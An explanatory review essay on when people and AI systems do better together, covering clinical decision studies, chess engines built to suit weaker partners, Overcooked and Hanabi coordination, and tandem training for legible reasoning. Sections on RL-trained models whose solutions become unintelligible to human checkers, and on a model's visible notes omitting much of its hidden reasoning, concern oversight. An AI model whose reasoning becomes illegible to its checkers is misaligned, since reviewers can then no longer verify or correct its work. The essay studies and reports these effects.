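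Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is ultimately unavoidable if AI keeps improving and people's use of it doesn't. That also requires the AI to have enough evidence. In their model, it has access to only some of the clues, and if the person knows a lot that it lacks, its evidence may be too limited for it to reach the threshold for automation. They don't measure how much the person's and the AI's evidence overlap in real jobs, leaving that to later work, so the thresholds illustrate a mechanism and are not yet a guide to any particular workplace.

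### Who corrects whom

The conditions for synergy are simpler when stated in terms of mistakes. Suppose the doctor uses B on 1,000 of the clinic's cases and sorts them perfectly, deciding the hard half herself and leaving the easy half to B. B would get 850 right alone. If her mistakes on the hard half are unrelated to B's, she corrects 138 of its errors there and spoils 28 of its right answers, a net gain of 110 that brings the total to 960. She would get 920 right alone, and B corrects 40 of her errors on the easy half and spoils nothing, which also gives 960.

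Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove that this holds in general. If the shared answer is always the final decision when the person and the AI agree, the pair does better than either alone exactly when two conditions hold: the AI is wrong more often than right when the person overrides it, and the person's own answer is wrong more often than right when she defers to the AI. If one partner is more accurate alone, only the condition on correcting that partner needs checking, because it implies the other. When the AI is the more accurate partner, that condition is the earlier requirement that the person correct more answers than she spoils.

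Campagner and colleagues applied the conditions to seven sets of medical decisions. In each, clinicians recorded their own diagnosis, saw the AI's and then gave a final answer. The last two columns below, calculated from the published counts, give the percentage of cases in which clinicians kept a right answer that differed from the AI's, and the percentage in which they replaced a wrong answer with the AI's right one.

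| Task | Clinician alone | AI alone | Together | Kept a right answer | Adopted a correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76 | 80 | 77 | 91 | 16 |
| Heart traces | 59 | 70 | 66 | 86 | 41 |
| Bleeding risk | 73 | 83 | 78 | 85 | 37 |
| Bowel inflammation | 78 | 81 | 80 | 85 | 34 |
| Colitis activity | 83 | 80 | 84 | 78 | 34 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77 | 73 | 80 | 64 | 77 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79 | 78 | 88 | 90 | 81 |

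The AI raised the clinicians' accuracy on all seven tasks, but clinicians using the AI did better than either alone only on the last three. Those are also the only three on which the clinicians alone were more accurate than the AI. The largest gain, on spinal X-rays, comes from 288 decisions about only 12 images. The AI was a real tool in the last two tasks and a simulation in the other five.

Campagner and colleagues describe the four failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI erodes people's willingness to correct it. Their counts suggest instead that clinicians accepted too few of the AI's corrections. On those four tasks, clinicians adopted only 16 to 41% of its corrections, while keeping 85 to 91% of the right answers that it disputed. The colorectal specialists gave up their right answers most readily but still achieved synergy, because they also adopted most of the corrections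 they were offered.

Part of the problem follows from the arithmetic given earlier. As the AI's lead over a clinician grows, the clinician loses more by resisting its advice as much as before.

### The average over many experiments

In a much larger review in 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern. Across 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by an average of 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval, 0.07 to 0.39). They did better than either alone when people were stronger than the AI at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. The results for hotel reviews and bird pictures described earlier fit this pattern.

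We would expect this if people start from their own judgment and move only part of the way towards the AI's. A few good corrections are then enough to lift the pair above both partners when the person is stronger, but they leave the pair somewhere between the two when the AI is stronger. The clinicians in the table behaved roughly like this on five of the seven tasks, though the review's averages can't confirm this interpretation.

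A system's solo score gives some information about synergy if someone also tests people on the same questions. It matters whether the system scores above or below the people who will use it. Leaderboards, which rank systems against each other, usually omit that comparison.

The effect also depended on the type of task, with pairing reducing performance on decisions and improving it on tasks that involved creating content. MIT Sloan, the reviewers' business school, said the promising cases included creative work with generative AI. But the synergy Merali's professionals showed on analysis and writing turned negative with the strongest models, so the advantage in creative work may have depended on models that were not yet very good at it.

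The review covers only studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, according to the abstract reproduced by The Living Library, so it includes no systems released since then. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that the overall loss disappears when the analysis includes only studies from 2022 and 2023, which could mean that newer systems make better partners. However, the later analysis of generative AI by Vaccaro and colleagues again found a loss, with a confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.52 standard deviations. This interval overlaps a lot with the earlier one, so the gap has not clearly widened, but there is no sign that it has closed.

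Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed one of the better-known successes. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues had found that people who talked with a language model answered hard questions better than people or the model did alone, and suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. Recchia and colleagues found that people were less likely to answer factual questions correctly if the conversation went beyond one exchange. People may have succeeded partly through a much simpler strategy of answering the question themselves when they knew the answer and trusting the model when they didn't.

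That strategy is close to the accept-or-solve rule, and it does produce synergy, but it depends on people knowing things the model doesn't and recognizing which things those are. As models learn more, people will less often know something the model doesn't. Checking the model's answers may also do little to help people recognize when they know better. When Recchia and colleagues let people research a model's answers online, they became more confident in those answers, even the wrong ones.

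### Whether people only add error

On decisions where the AI is more accurate than people, a person and an AI together have on average done worse than the AI alone. This is the best evidence for the view that people only add error, but it doesn't show that the errors are unavoidable. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) shows that some of them depend on who is watching.

Almog hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork to sort 50 blurred pictures into 16 categories. For each picture, they chose an answer, saw the recommendation of an AI system they knew was 85% accurate, and could then switch to it. A personnel specialist would help decide who was invited back at double the pay. The specialist would see only the final accuracy of a randomly chosen third of the workers, but for the rest would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

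Workers whose reliance on AI was private switched on 30.5% of pictures and reached a final accuracy of 79.1%, compared with 26.2% and 76.4% for workers whose reliance was visible. The visible group switched less often but no more selectively. When Almog cancelled 14% of the private group's switches at random, that group's gain from AI fell from 23.8 points to 20.4, almost the same as the visible group's 20.3. All the workers knew that the specialist had been told to judge them only on how accurate they would be at the same AI-assisted task.

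The workers had reason to fear that switching to the AI's answer would count against them. Almog later asked some of them to rate other workers' records, with a bonus that depended only on accuracy. These raters penalized three additional switches to the AI's answer slightly more than one wrong answer. Telling workers that the specialist already knew about their strong track record did not change their behavior.

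No worker was more accurate alone than the AI, but 24.7% of workers whose reliance on it was private beat its 85% accuracy when they worked with it. Making reliance visible reduced that share to 18.5%. Almog treats these workers as successful collaborators. Some of them were lucky, because a worker whose true accuracy was 79.1%, the private group's average, would get at least 43 of 50 pictures right about 15% of the time. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the harm visibility does to collaboration than for a special talent in a quarter of the workers. Riedl and Weidmann's separate measure of collaborative ability is stronger evidence that people differ in this ability.

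Even when workers' reliance on the AI was private, the average pair scored about 6 points below the AI alone. If a firm could use only this AI system and these workers, and cared only about accuracy on these pictures, it should have let the AI decide alone.

Chess is the usual example of a person and a program doing better together than either alone. In 1998 the world champion Garry Kasparov introduced advanced chess, in which each player could consult a chess program during the game. The program was meant to calculate tactics while the person supplied strategy. In the later freestyle format, teams could combine several people and programs. Ciancarini and Pareschi cite Kasparov's recollection that weaker chess players could make up for it by coordinating several programs well.

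As chess programs improved, the human contribution changed. A 2023 study by Krakowski and colleagues, which Ciancarini and Pareschi summarize, compared ordinary tournaments with tournaments for programs and for human-program teams. Once strong programs were involved, skill at chess became a poorer predictor of results, while skill at choosing, configuring and tuning the programs began to matter. Ciancarini and Pareschi argue that when picking individual moves, a person working with a much stronger program has few chances to improve its choice and many to spoil it. But they think people can still contribute by setting goals, choosing tools and handling exceptions.

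Chess may also be a poor guide to medicine or law because players and programs both see the whole board, so the person never knows a fact about the position that the program lacks. A doctor may know that a patient stopped taking her tablets last week. If that is not in her record, a more accurate system will not find it there, and the doctor may be able to act on it only by overriding the system.

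## Why a weaker partner may be unable to continue strong play

In many tasks, a person may take over partway through, and what she can achieve then depends on the situation the system has left her in. A developer may take over a half-finished program from an agent, or a driver may take the wheel after the car has chosen its lane. By contrast, when a doctor overrides a system's diagnosis, her decision settles that case and doesn't affect the next one.

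Suppose a strong chess player can either launch a risky attack or keep a solid position. Playing on alone, he would win 90% of games with the attack and 80% from the solid position. A weaker partner who took over would win 30% and 60%. If h is the probability that the partner has to finish the game, the team wins this percentage of its games:

attack: 90 − 60h

solid position: 80 − 20h

The attack is the better choice only if the partner finishes fewer than 25% of the games. If the partner finishes half, the team wins 60% of its games with the attack and 70% from the solid position. The attack would be the stronger player's best move when playing alone, but in this case the skill gap between the two players makes it a mistake.

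Even an equally skilled partner can fail to continue good play if it doesn't know the system's conventions. Systems that learn by self-play, meaning only with or against copies of themselves, can settle on private conventions, such as always passing each other on the left. Researchers can separate this cause from a skill gap by pairing a system with an equally strong partner from a separate training run. Any failure must then come from something other than a skill gap, such as a private convention.

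### Chess with a weaker teammate

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young et al., 2024) studied the skill gap using two chess engines, Leela and Maia. Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero, learned by self-play and searches possible continuations before it moves. The study used a small version rated about 3050, which is still superhuman. Maia learned to predict the moves people make in online games, and it doesn't search. Most of the experiments used the Maia trained on games by players rated 1100, roughly the 20th percentile on the chess site Lichess.

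Each team has a senior, the stronger engine, and a junior, which is Maia. In the tag-team game, a fair coin flip before each move determines whether the senior or the junior plays it, and the two can't consult. In hand and brain, a variant that people also play, the senior is the brain and names a type of piece, such as a knight. The junior is the hand and chooses which piece of that type to move and where. Grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said he often picks weaker moves as the brain because they suit his partner.

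The researchers built three kinds of senior that take the junior into account:

- The tree agent is Maia with search added. It looks ahead through the moves that Maia would play and judges positions as Maia would, so it plans for a game between weak players. It uses no strong engine at all.
- The expector has a copy of the junior and calculates what will probably happen next. In hand and brain, it considers the moves Maia is likely to make with each type of piece and names the type with the best average result.
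- The attuned agent is Leela after extra training on games between teams of Leela and Maia. The researchers generated 10,000 such games for each version.

In the tag-team game, the expector looks two moves ahead, one by each side. Either the senior (S) or the junior (J) could play each of them, which gives four equally likely cases. It plays the move with the highest value of

¼ (w_SS + w_SJ + w_JS + w_JJ)

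where w is the team's chance of winning in each case. The first letter shows who moves for the opponents and the second who then moves for the expector's own team.

All these teams played against a team of Leela and Maia. The table gives their win shares in percent, with a draw counting as half a win. Leela's row is 50 by definition, because its team would be playing a copy of itself.

| Senior | Alone against Leela | Tag team | Hand and brain |
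|---|---|---|---|
| Leela | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Tree agent | 0.5 | 56.5 | 60.0 |
| Expector | 14.0 | 66.5 | 56.5 |
| Attuned agent | 12.5 | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| Maia | 0.0 | 7.5 | 27.5 |

(The expector and the attuned agent have a separate version for each game, and the solo scores are for the tag-team versions. The other attuned agent scored 4.5% alone, and the other expector only names pieces, so it can't play alone.)

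All three agents lose heavily to Leela in ordinary chess but beat it when a weak player shares the decisions. Only the senior changes in this comparison, while the juniors, rules and opponents stay the same. The tree agent shows the largest contrast, with almost no chance against Leela when playing alone but a 60% win share as the brain.

Being weaker than Leela and more like the junior is not enough to make a senior a good partner. Hamade and colleagues tested this by making Maia the senior as well as the junior. The two Maias won only 7.5% of their tag-team games and 27.5% of their hand-and-brain games.

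That control also shows how much ordinary chess strength matters. In the tag-team game, replacing a Maia senior with Leela raises the win share by 42.5 points, and replacing Leela with the expector raises it by another 16.5. Someone who thinks capability carries over to collaboration could fairly argue that most of the benefit came from playing better chess.

Hand and brain is less favorable to Leela. Maia playing without a brain scored about 40% against the team of Leela and Maia. A Leela brain therefore raises the score by about 10 points, and a tree-agent brain raises it by about 20. A Maia brain lowers the score, probably because the hand sometimes has to move a piece it has no good move for.

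### Helping a partner and tricking an opponent

To find out how the agents won, Hamade and colleagues used Leela to estimate how much each move reduced the mover's chance of winning. In the expector's tag-team games, the expector lost an average of 1.37 percentage points per move and Leela lost 1.16, while the expector's junior lost 3.37 and Leela's junior lost 4.21. The 0.84-point difference between the juniors more than made up for the expector's 0.21-point disadvantage against Leela.

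A senior can open such a gap in several ways. It can trick the opposing junior into a bad reply on the next move, leave its own junior a position in which the next move is easier, or steer the game over a longer period towards positions that favor its own junior. The table gives these effects in percentage points of winning chance per move.

| Effect in the tag-team game | Tree agent | Expector | Attuned agent |
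|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking the opposing junior | 0.54 | 1.38 | 0.25 |
| Helping its own junior, if the opposing junior moves in between | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| Helping its own junior, if Leela moves in between | 0.46 | 1.88 | 0.25 |
| Indirect effect over a longer period | 0.56 | −0.18 | 0.37 |

Leela also helped its own junior, by 0.12 to 0.34 points, so the attuned agent is not unusual in doing so. The expector's effects are immediate, as expected from an agent that looks only two moves ahead. The tree and attuned agents rely more on the indirect effect. Hamade and colleagues measured this effect by comparing the two juniors, so their measure can't distinguish helping one's own junior from hindering the other.

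The difference between tricking the opposing junior and helping one's own partner matters outside chess, because a nurse or a bookkeeper usually has no opposing junior to trick. Hamade and colleagues built one expector that only tricks and another that only helps. The tricking version scored 62.5% and the helping version 57.0%, so an expector can gain most of the lead over Leela without helping its partner. The helping version is the better guide to cooperative work, and it still beat a much stronger engine. Its score may understate the benefit of helping, because this version wrongly assumes that Leela plays every opposing move.

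The tree agent's 60% result in hand and brain needs the same caution. Its junior's moves were slightly worse, by about 0.2 points, than those it would have chosen freely. Part of the gain came from the opponents playing worse. They lost 4.8 points on their next move after the tree agent had changed its junior's choice of piece, compared with 3.8 after Leela had done so.

One variant of the attuned agent offers evidence on whether compatibility reduces solo strength. The original agent learned from both engines' moves in its training games. A version that learned only from Leela's moves scored 36.5% against Leela in ordinary chess, well above the original, but its tag-team win share was 52%, compared with the original's 55%. Learning from both engines thus went with slightly better teamwork and much weaker solo play, though the comparison isn't exact because the Leela-only version also trained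 on four times as many games. Hamade and colleagues think that learning Maia's moves let the attuned agent search partly through the moves its partner would make, which would explain both the gain and the loss.

Their paper treats compatibility as a form of interpretability. A strong agent's action counts as interpretable if a weaker agent can find an effective way to follow it up. This definition is useful in chess, where a good move may have no short explanation, and anyone can measure compatibility by letting the weaker agent play on. The definition is also narrow, because the weaker agent can follow up a move effectively without understanding it.

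### From an imitation to a person

These experiments used Maia in place of human players. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in real games by the weakest of three groups of players, the 1100 version of Maia predicted 51% of moves. Leela matched about 40% of the players' moves, and Stockfish, another leading engine, about 36%. Maia is closer to a weak player than a strong engine is, but it still fails to predict about half of such players' moves.

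The expector also had an exact copy of its junior, which is not available for a human partner. In a harder test, Hamade and colleagues paired it with 23 engines, each imitating one real player rated between 1400 and 1900, and gave it only the general Maia model for the nearest rating. Its median win share was 53.3%, and it scored significantly above 50% with 18 of the 23. With only a rough model of its partner, the expector therefore kept some of its lead but lost most of it.

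The agents did worse when their partner was stronger than the one they were built for. The researchers replaced the 1100 juniors with Maias trained on players rated 1900, without adjusting the seniors. The expector's tag-team result dropped from 66.5% to 53%, the tree agent's to 41.5%, and the attuned agent's result in hand and brain to 37.5%. Hamade and colleagues suspect that seniors built for a very weak player take risks to set traps, which backfire against someone who sees them. Seniors built for the 1900 juniors still beat Leela in every case when paired with the weaker ones, though usually by less. A developer who is unsure of users' skill may therefore do better to overestimate it than to underestimate it.

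To work well with a weaker partner, an agent needs to suit the kind of mistakes that partner makes as well as its skill level. The researchers weakened Stockfish until it played about as well as the 1100 Maia, but in a very different style. When paired with the weakened Stockfish, the expector and the attuned agent designed for Maia each scored 44%, while an expector designed for the weakened Stockfish scored 55%.

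This shows that the problem is possible for people and has a plausible mechanism, but not how large it is. A person might do better than Maia after a difficult handoff, because she can stop and think, and over several games she can learn what her partner is trying to do. She might also do worse, because a position she doesn't understand may rattle her. Hamade and colleagues say the natural next step is to run experiments with human players.

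Tag-team chess experiments with humans as the weaker partners are feasible, because Lichess could supply the players. For *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) put a human-like engine called Allie on the site, where 2,412 people played 7,483 games against versions of it and against Maia. Allie's best version came within 49 rating points of its opponents' strength on average. The people in that study played against the engines rather than alongside them.

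### Evaluations that assume perfect play

People who use strong chess engines as advisers face a similar problem. An engine scores each position in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), on the assumption that both sides will play the best moves from there. A beginner is less likely than the engine to keep a one-pawn advantage that depends on four exact moves in a row.

Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, tries to measure how often this happens. Write Δ for the gap in evaluation between the best move and the second best, and Δ₀ for the smallest gap that a player can reliably notice. In his model, the player finds the best move with probability

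p = 1 / (1 + e^−(Δ/Δ₀))

A player's chance of following the engine's whole line is the product of these probabilities for every move in it, including the opponent's moves, which the player has to foresee. Barthelemy sets Δ₀ at 10 centipawns for experts, 50 for intermediate players and 100 for beginners. If the gap is 50 centipawns at each of eight successive moves (four by each side), an expert follows the whole line 95% of the time, an intermediate player 8% and a beginner 2%.

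Barthelemy converts the probability into entropy, S = −log₂(product), which is the number of yes-or-no choices the player has to guess correctly. He treats four bits, a chance of 1 in 16, as about the limit of what people can manage. In 100 games from the 2023 World Rapid Championship, eight-move sequences averaged between 6 and 7 bits for beginners, a chance of roughly 1 in 100. Experts were often below 4 bits but struggled when the position was nearly even, and about 64% of the positions were within one pawn of even. Barthelemy concludes that engine evaluations often have limited practical value for human players, and that engines should also show how hard the line is to play.

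The skill levels in this study are settings in a formula, and no beginners took part. Entropy is also an imperfect measure of the risk in a handoff. A player who chooses eight times between two equally good moves gets the maximum entropy of 8 bits, but loses nothing by picking either one. The model treats a move far better than all the others as easy to find, yet a weak player is in most danger when a position has only one good move and that move isn't obvious. High entropy therefore shows that a player will leave the engine's line, but not whether leaving it will hurt. For handoffs, the loss that Hamade and colleagues measured after each junior's move is more useful.

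### Partners who expect a copy of themselves

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain why programs trained by self-play have beaten people but may not work well with them. In a competitive game, a program that expects perfect play from its opponent does better when the opponent errs. In their example, it expects a payoff of 3 and gets 7. In a cooperative game, the program may choose a move that leads to a payoff of 8 only if its partner makes the right reply. If the partner replies differently, both get 1.

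The researchers tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it on a dish for 20 points. One agent trained by self-play, and another trained in a group of three agents that learned together. A third trained with a model that had learned to imitate recorded games between people. Each agent trained separately for each of five kitchens.

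The self-play agents did extremely well when paired with each other, but much worse when the researchers paired them with a second model of human play, built from different recordings than the first. A program that only copied people was often as good a partner or better, and the agent trained with the first human model did better still. Conventions did not account for all of the self-play agents' loss. Their new partner was also a slower cook, so even an agent trained with that exact partner scored less than two self-play agents did together.

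Sixty people recruited online each played all five kitchens with one of the three agents. Those paired with the agent trained on the human model scored highest in three kitchens, and about as high as those paired with the best self-play agent in the other two. The difference across all five kitchens was statistically significant. That analysis excludes games in which participants mainly got in the agent's way to see what it would do. With those games included, the advantage over self-play falls just short of significance (p = 0.06).

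In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top pot, so it waited there while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, its strategy relied on both cooks walking in one particular direction for each part of the job, and it kept colliding with people until they gave way. These are conventions, since walking clockwise is no better than walking counterclockwise as long as both cooks go the same way.

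People could learn these habits and work around them, but the imitations couldn't. Carroll and colleagues think this is why the gap was smaller with people than in simulation. Because people can adapt, a short experiment may overstate the lasting harm of a private convention, at least when the convention is simple enough to notice. The person then has to do all the adapting, however.

Carroll and colleagues also raise a rival explanation. An agent that has only played with itself has seen few of the situations that other players create, so it may fail because the situation is new, not because it expects a particular reply. *OvercookedV2* (2025) gives some support for this. In the simplest kitchen, where one cook can do every step, the agents still stalled when people did something unusual, such as leaving plates on several counters. Some stood in a corner, and others repeatedly picked up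 and put down the same onion. They could have finished the soup without any cooperation, so a disagreement over conventions does not fully explain why they stalled.

### Hanabi and the players' own view

Conventions are harder to avoid in the card game Hanabi. Players see everyone's cards except their own, and they may give only a few hints about colors and numbers. Together they try to play the cards in order, for a maximum of 25 points. Because hints are scarce, good players use each one to convey more than its literal meaning. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned to use the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the newest card was safe to play, a convention no person would guess.

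*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) reports that a self-play agent averaged 23.99 points with itself but 20.99 with agents that differed only in their seed, the random numbers used at the start of training. Those partners had learned the same game by the same method, so the three-point loss comes from the habits each had happened to acquire rather than a gap in skill.

The paper's method, other-play, randomly relabels interchangeable features of the game, such as the colors, for one of the two players during training. The agent then can't give "red" a secret meaning, because its partner may see the card as blue. Members of a board game club averaged 15.8 points when they played with an agent trained this way. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) compares this with about 15 for people playing with the best rule-based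 agent, and 17 for pairs of people on a Hanabi website. These averages come from different groups of players, so the differences between them mean little, but all are far below the 24 that an agent gets when it plays with itself.

Scores aren't the only result that matters to a partner. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had people play with both a learned agent and a rule-based one without telling them which was which. The game scores showed no statistical difference, but the players generally viewed the learned agent negatively. A benchmark based on the team's score would have rated the two agents as equal despite the players' different views of them.

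Programs with hand-written rules, like those with learned behavior, can rely on conventions that a human partner doesn't know. According to *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), the rule-based program SmartBot works out what its cards are by assuming that all other players follow SmartBot's own policy. If they don't, it can conclude that one of its cards has no possible value.

People also rated later learned agents much more highly. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) reports a study in which 241 people each played four games with one Hanabi agent and four with another. Agents based on off-belief learning, which trains an agent not to read hidden meanings into its partner's moves, received some of the highest ratings for teamwork, above the rule-based agents. This reverses the earlier preference for rule-based agents and suggests that people disliked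 the earlier learned agents because of how they were trained, not because they were learned. Agents that scored better with other AI agents did not necessarily get better ratings from people, so testing an agent with unfamiliar AI partners can measure its flexibility but can't replace asking human partners.

### Training for unfamiliar partners

The obvious remedy is to train an agent with more kinds of partners. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) does this with partners that each follow a different convention.

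In a ring-shaped Overcooked kitchen, 25 people played with four agents. Two people, one of them an expert, averaged 3.25 in the same kitchen, and only the agent trained with the paper's full method beat that average (p = 0.045). Where conventions disagreed, the ordinary self-play convention suited about half of the situations, so an agent that knew only that convention would have been wrong in the rest.

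A varied set of training partners can still share a trait that people lack. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where tomato soup takes many more steps than onion soup. Partners trained to score points all make onion soup, however much their conventions differ. An agent trained with them then spoils the soup of a person who prefers tomatoes. This happens because she wants something the score doesn't reward, not because she is confused or unskilled. The paper proposes adding training partners with other preferences, even ones that lower the score.

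Carroll and colleagues also suggested training one agent on many kitchens so that it would learn more general habits. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) combines this with varied partners. When agents played with other agents in 100 new kitchens, those trained in a single kitchen failed, even if they had trained with varied partners. In the same tests, varying both kitchens and partners during training worked better than varying kitchens alone. The researchers also had 73 people play with six kinds of agent, and they report that their combined method coordinated better than the earlier ones.

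This line of work weakens the claim that strong self-play agents must be poor partners. It doesn't show that an agent's self-play score predicts how well it works with others, because the improvements came from changing the agent's training partners and environments, not from raising that score.

### Shorthand in a frontier language model

Language models have an advantage over Hanabi agents because they first learn from human writing, which teaches them human conventions. But rewarding a model only for solving problems does not encourage it to keep its working readable for others. This concern is one reason for training language models alongside weaker ones.

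ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, kept notes in a shorthand it made up as it played. One plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colors of two mechanisms. Other notes record a position, or match each control to its coordinates on the screen. ARC Prize had seen similar behavior in other models, but found Astra's notes unusually precise and dense.

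The plan makes sense once a reader knows that the numbers are colors, and ARC Prize's staff could translate it, so this isn't a private convention like those in Hanabi. The shorthand resembles an expert's scribbled notes, which take a colleague longer to read but don't mislead her. A weaker partner might still not see why the mechanisms should move in that order, and would then be stuck as soon as something unexpected happened.

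ARC Prize's two sets of scores give a hint of how much the notes leave out. In its Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the visible notes that it chooses to keep. In the other, the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. The scores in percent depend on how much reasoning effort the testers allowed:

| Reasoning effort | Visible notes only | Hidden reasoning kept |
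|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

When Astra works from its notes alone, it is doing a sort of handoff to itself, with no gap in skill or difference in conventions. Even at maximum effort, it kept only about 64% of the score it got with its hidden reasoning. The right-hand column barely changes while the left-hand column more than triples, so a nearly perfect score is a poor indicator of whether the visible notes are enough to continue from. The two harnesses also manage long conversations differently, which may explain part of the difference.

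A person taking over from Astra would be less capable, but she could look at the game herself, and people can solve all of these games. The handoff might therefore only slow her down. The notes would matter more on harder work, where she couldn't start over. In another setup, Astra could write and run code, and it built small programs such as a maze solver for a particular game. A partner could use the maze solver without understanding it, at least until the maze changed.

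The CentaurBench rankings don't show whether the guidance that failed to help the weaker model was too advanced, too terse or simply bad. Researchers could run a sharper test by stopping Astra halfway through a level and handing the game to a person or a weaker model, with Astra's shorthand notes, the same notes in plain English, or no notes. If plain English fixed the problem, the shorthand caused it. If the partner still failed where Astra would have succeeded, the cause would be the position Astra left.

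## Training a strong system alongside a weaker partner

A developer who wants notes that are easier to follow than Astra's could ask the model for plain English or train it on examples of clear solutions. Both methods require the developer to decide in advance what counts as clear, which depends on who will read the solution. In *Tandem Training for Language Models*, West, Anderson and colleagues (2025) instead propose letting a weaker model write part of each solution during training. The stronger model is rewarded only when the two reach the right answer. They hope this will make the stronger model easier to follow without making it worse at working alone.

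### Rewarding only the final answer

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a standard way to teach language models to reason. The model writes out a solution, a program compares the final answer with the correct one, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. In a common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model attempts each problem several times, and training compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If two of eight attempts are right, each right one gets a positive weight three times as large as the negative weight on each wrong one.

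Every word in an attempt gets the same weight, whether it belongs to a clear deduction or a lucky guess. Two solutions with the same final answer earn the same reward, even if nobody can follow one of them.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for correct answers to grade-school math problems, and gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each of its solutions. Before the training, the contractors could reliably tell right solutions from wrong ones. Afterwards they were slower and less accurate. The model had started solving the question in several ways within each solution, and later its writing became largely unintelligible, though it still reached the right answers.

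Readers had only 45 seconds, so longer solutions alone would hurt their performance, and people with more time might have done better. But the decline was steepest on questions the model couldn't reliably solve, where a reader's check matters most.

Some of the unusual behavior a model learns in training may improve its performance. Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, cite analyses that trace part of the gains from RLVR to the points where the trained model differs most from the original model. If those differences are what make it better at math, a developer who removes them to help a weaker partner will lose some of the improvement.

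### Strong models as partners for other models

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, had 32 language models solve small mazes. In one version, two agents each got a map with about half of the squares hidden, and they had to talk until they agreed on every move. The researchers also gave both half-maps to a single model, which separates the difficulty of combining the maps from that of working with a partner. Almost every model did worse with a copy of itself than alone. In one failed conversation, the first agent gave coordinates as row and column, and its copy read them as column and row.

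These partners were equally skilled, so a skill gap can't explain the loss. Larger models and models trained to reason mostly did better in pairs as well, which fits the view that capability carries over. There were exceptions, such as Grok 3, which did worse in a pair than the smaller Grok 3 mini.

Speaking order also mattered. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when it spoke second, on a scale where 1 means reaching the goal. When o3 opened, it set out a coordinate system and asked for the information it lacked, but when it spoke second, it partly copied its partner's vaguer style. A single opening message from o3 also helped two copies of a weaker model a lot, while bringing o3 in late helped less. People usually send the first message when they talk to an AI system, so a strong model may often be in the less favorable position.

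A different test measures whether a weaker model can finish reasoning that a stronger one started. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected about 84,000 pieces of written reasoning from 12 open models. They cut each piece off at many points, gave the first part to a much weaker model, and recorded how often it reached the right answer. More accurate models tended to write reasoning that helped the weaker model less, with a correlation of −0.39.

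The published table doesn't really support the stronger claim in their abstract that the best-performing models ranked lowest. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model and ranked 11th of 12 for usefulness, but Kimi K2 Thinking was third for accuracy and first for usefulness. The correlation between accuracy and usefulness, calculated from the 12 models' overall ranks, is only about −0.17, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few models. The models also differ in many ways besides accuracy, so comparing them can't show the effect of training for accuracy.

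### How tandem training works

West and colleagues adapted their method from the chess experiments of Hamade and colleagues. It uses two language models, a senior that learns and a junior whose parameters stay fixed. Both read the same math problem, and a coin flip decides which model starts writing. Before each new word, another flip decides which model writes it. Both models see everything written so far, but they can't consult each other, as in tag-team chess.

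A program then checks the final answer and gives one reward to the whole solution. Training updates only the senior. If the senior writes something the junior can't continue sensibly, the solution will probably go wrong and get no reward, so nobody has to specify what the junior finds difficult. Because the senior can't predict when the junior will take over, its writing has to stay easy to continue throughout. West and colleagues call this property handoff robustness and define intelligibility as this property.

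They tried this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with versions of the small model Llama 2. The senior had trained on GSM8K's solutions, which repeat each calculation inside double angle brackets. It used this notation in 99% of its answers and got 39% of the test problems right. The junior, an ordinary chat version, didn't use the notation and got 24% right. Within 20 training updates, the senior stopped using the notation. Its accuracy working alone was 33% at that point and later settled at about 30%, still above the junior's.

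When the researchers trained the senior the same way but without the junior, it kept the notation in 99% of its answers, so the junior's involvement caused the change. Accuracy also fell in this run, from 40% to 34%, which suggests most of the loss came from their very simple learning method. That method discarded every failed solution, and the successful ones came disproportionately from easy problems. A revised version also learned from failures and gave less weight to the junior's words. It kept accuracy at about 40%, and the notation still disappeared.

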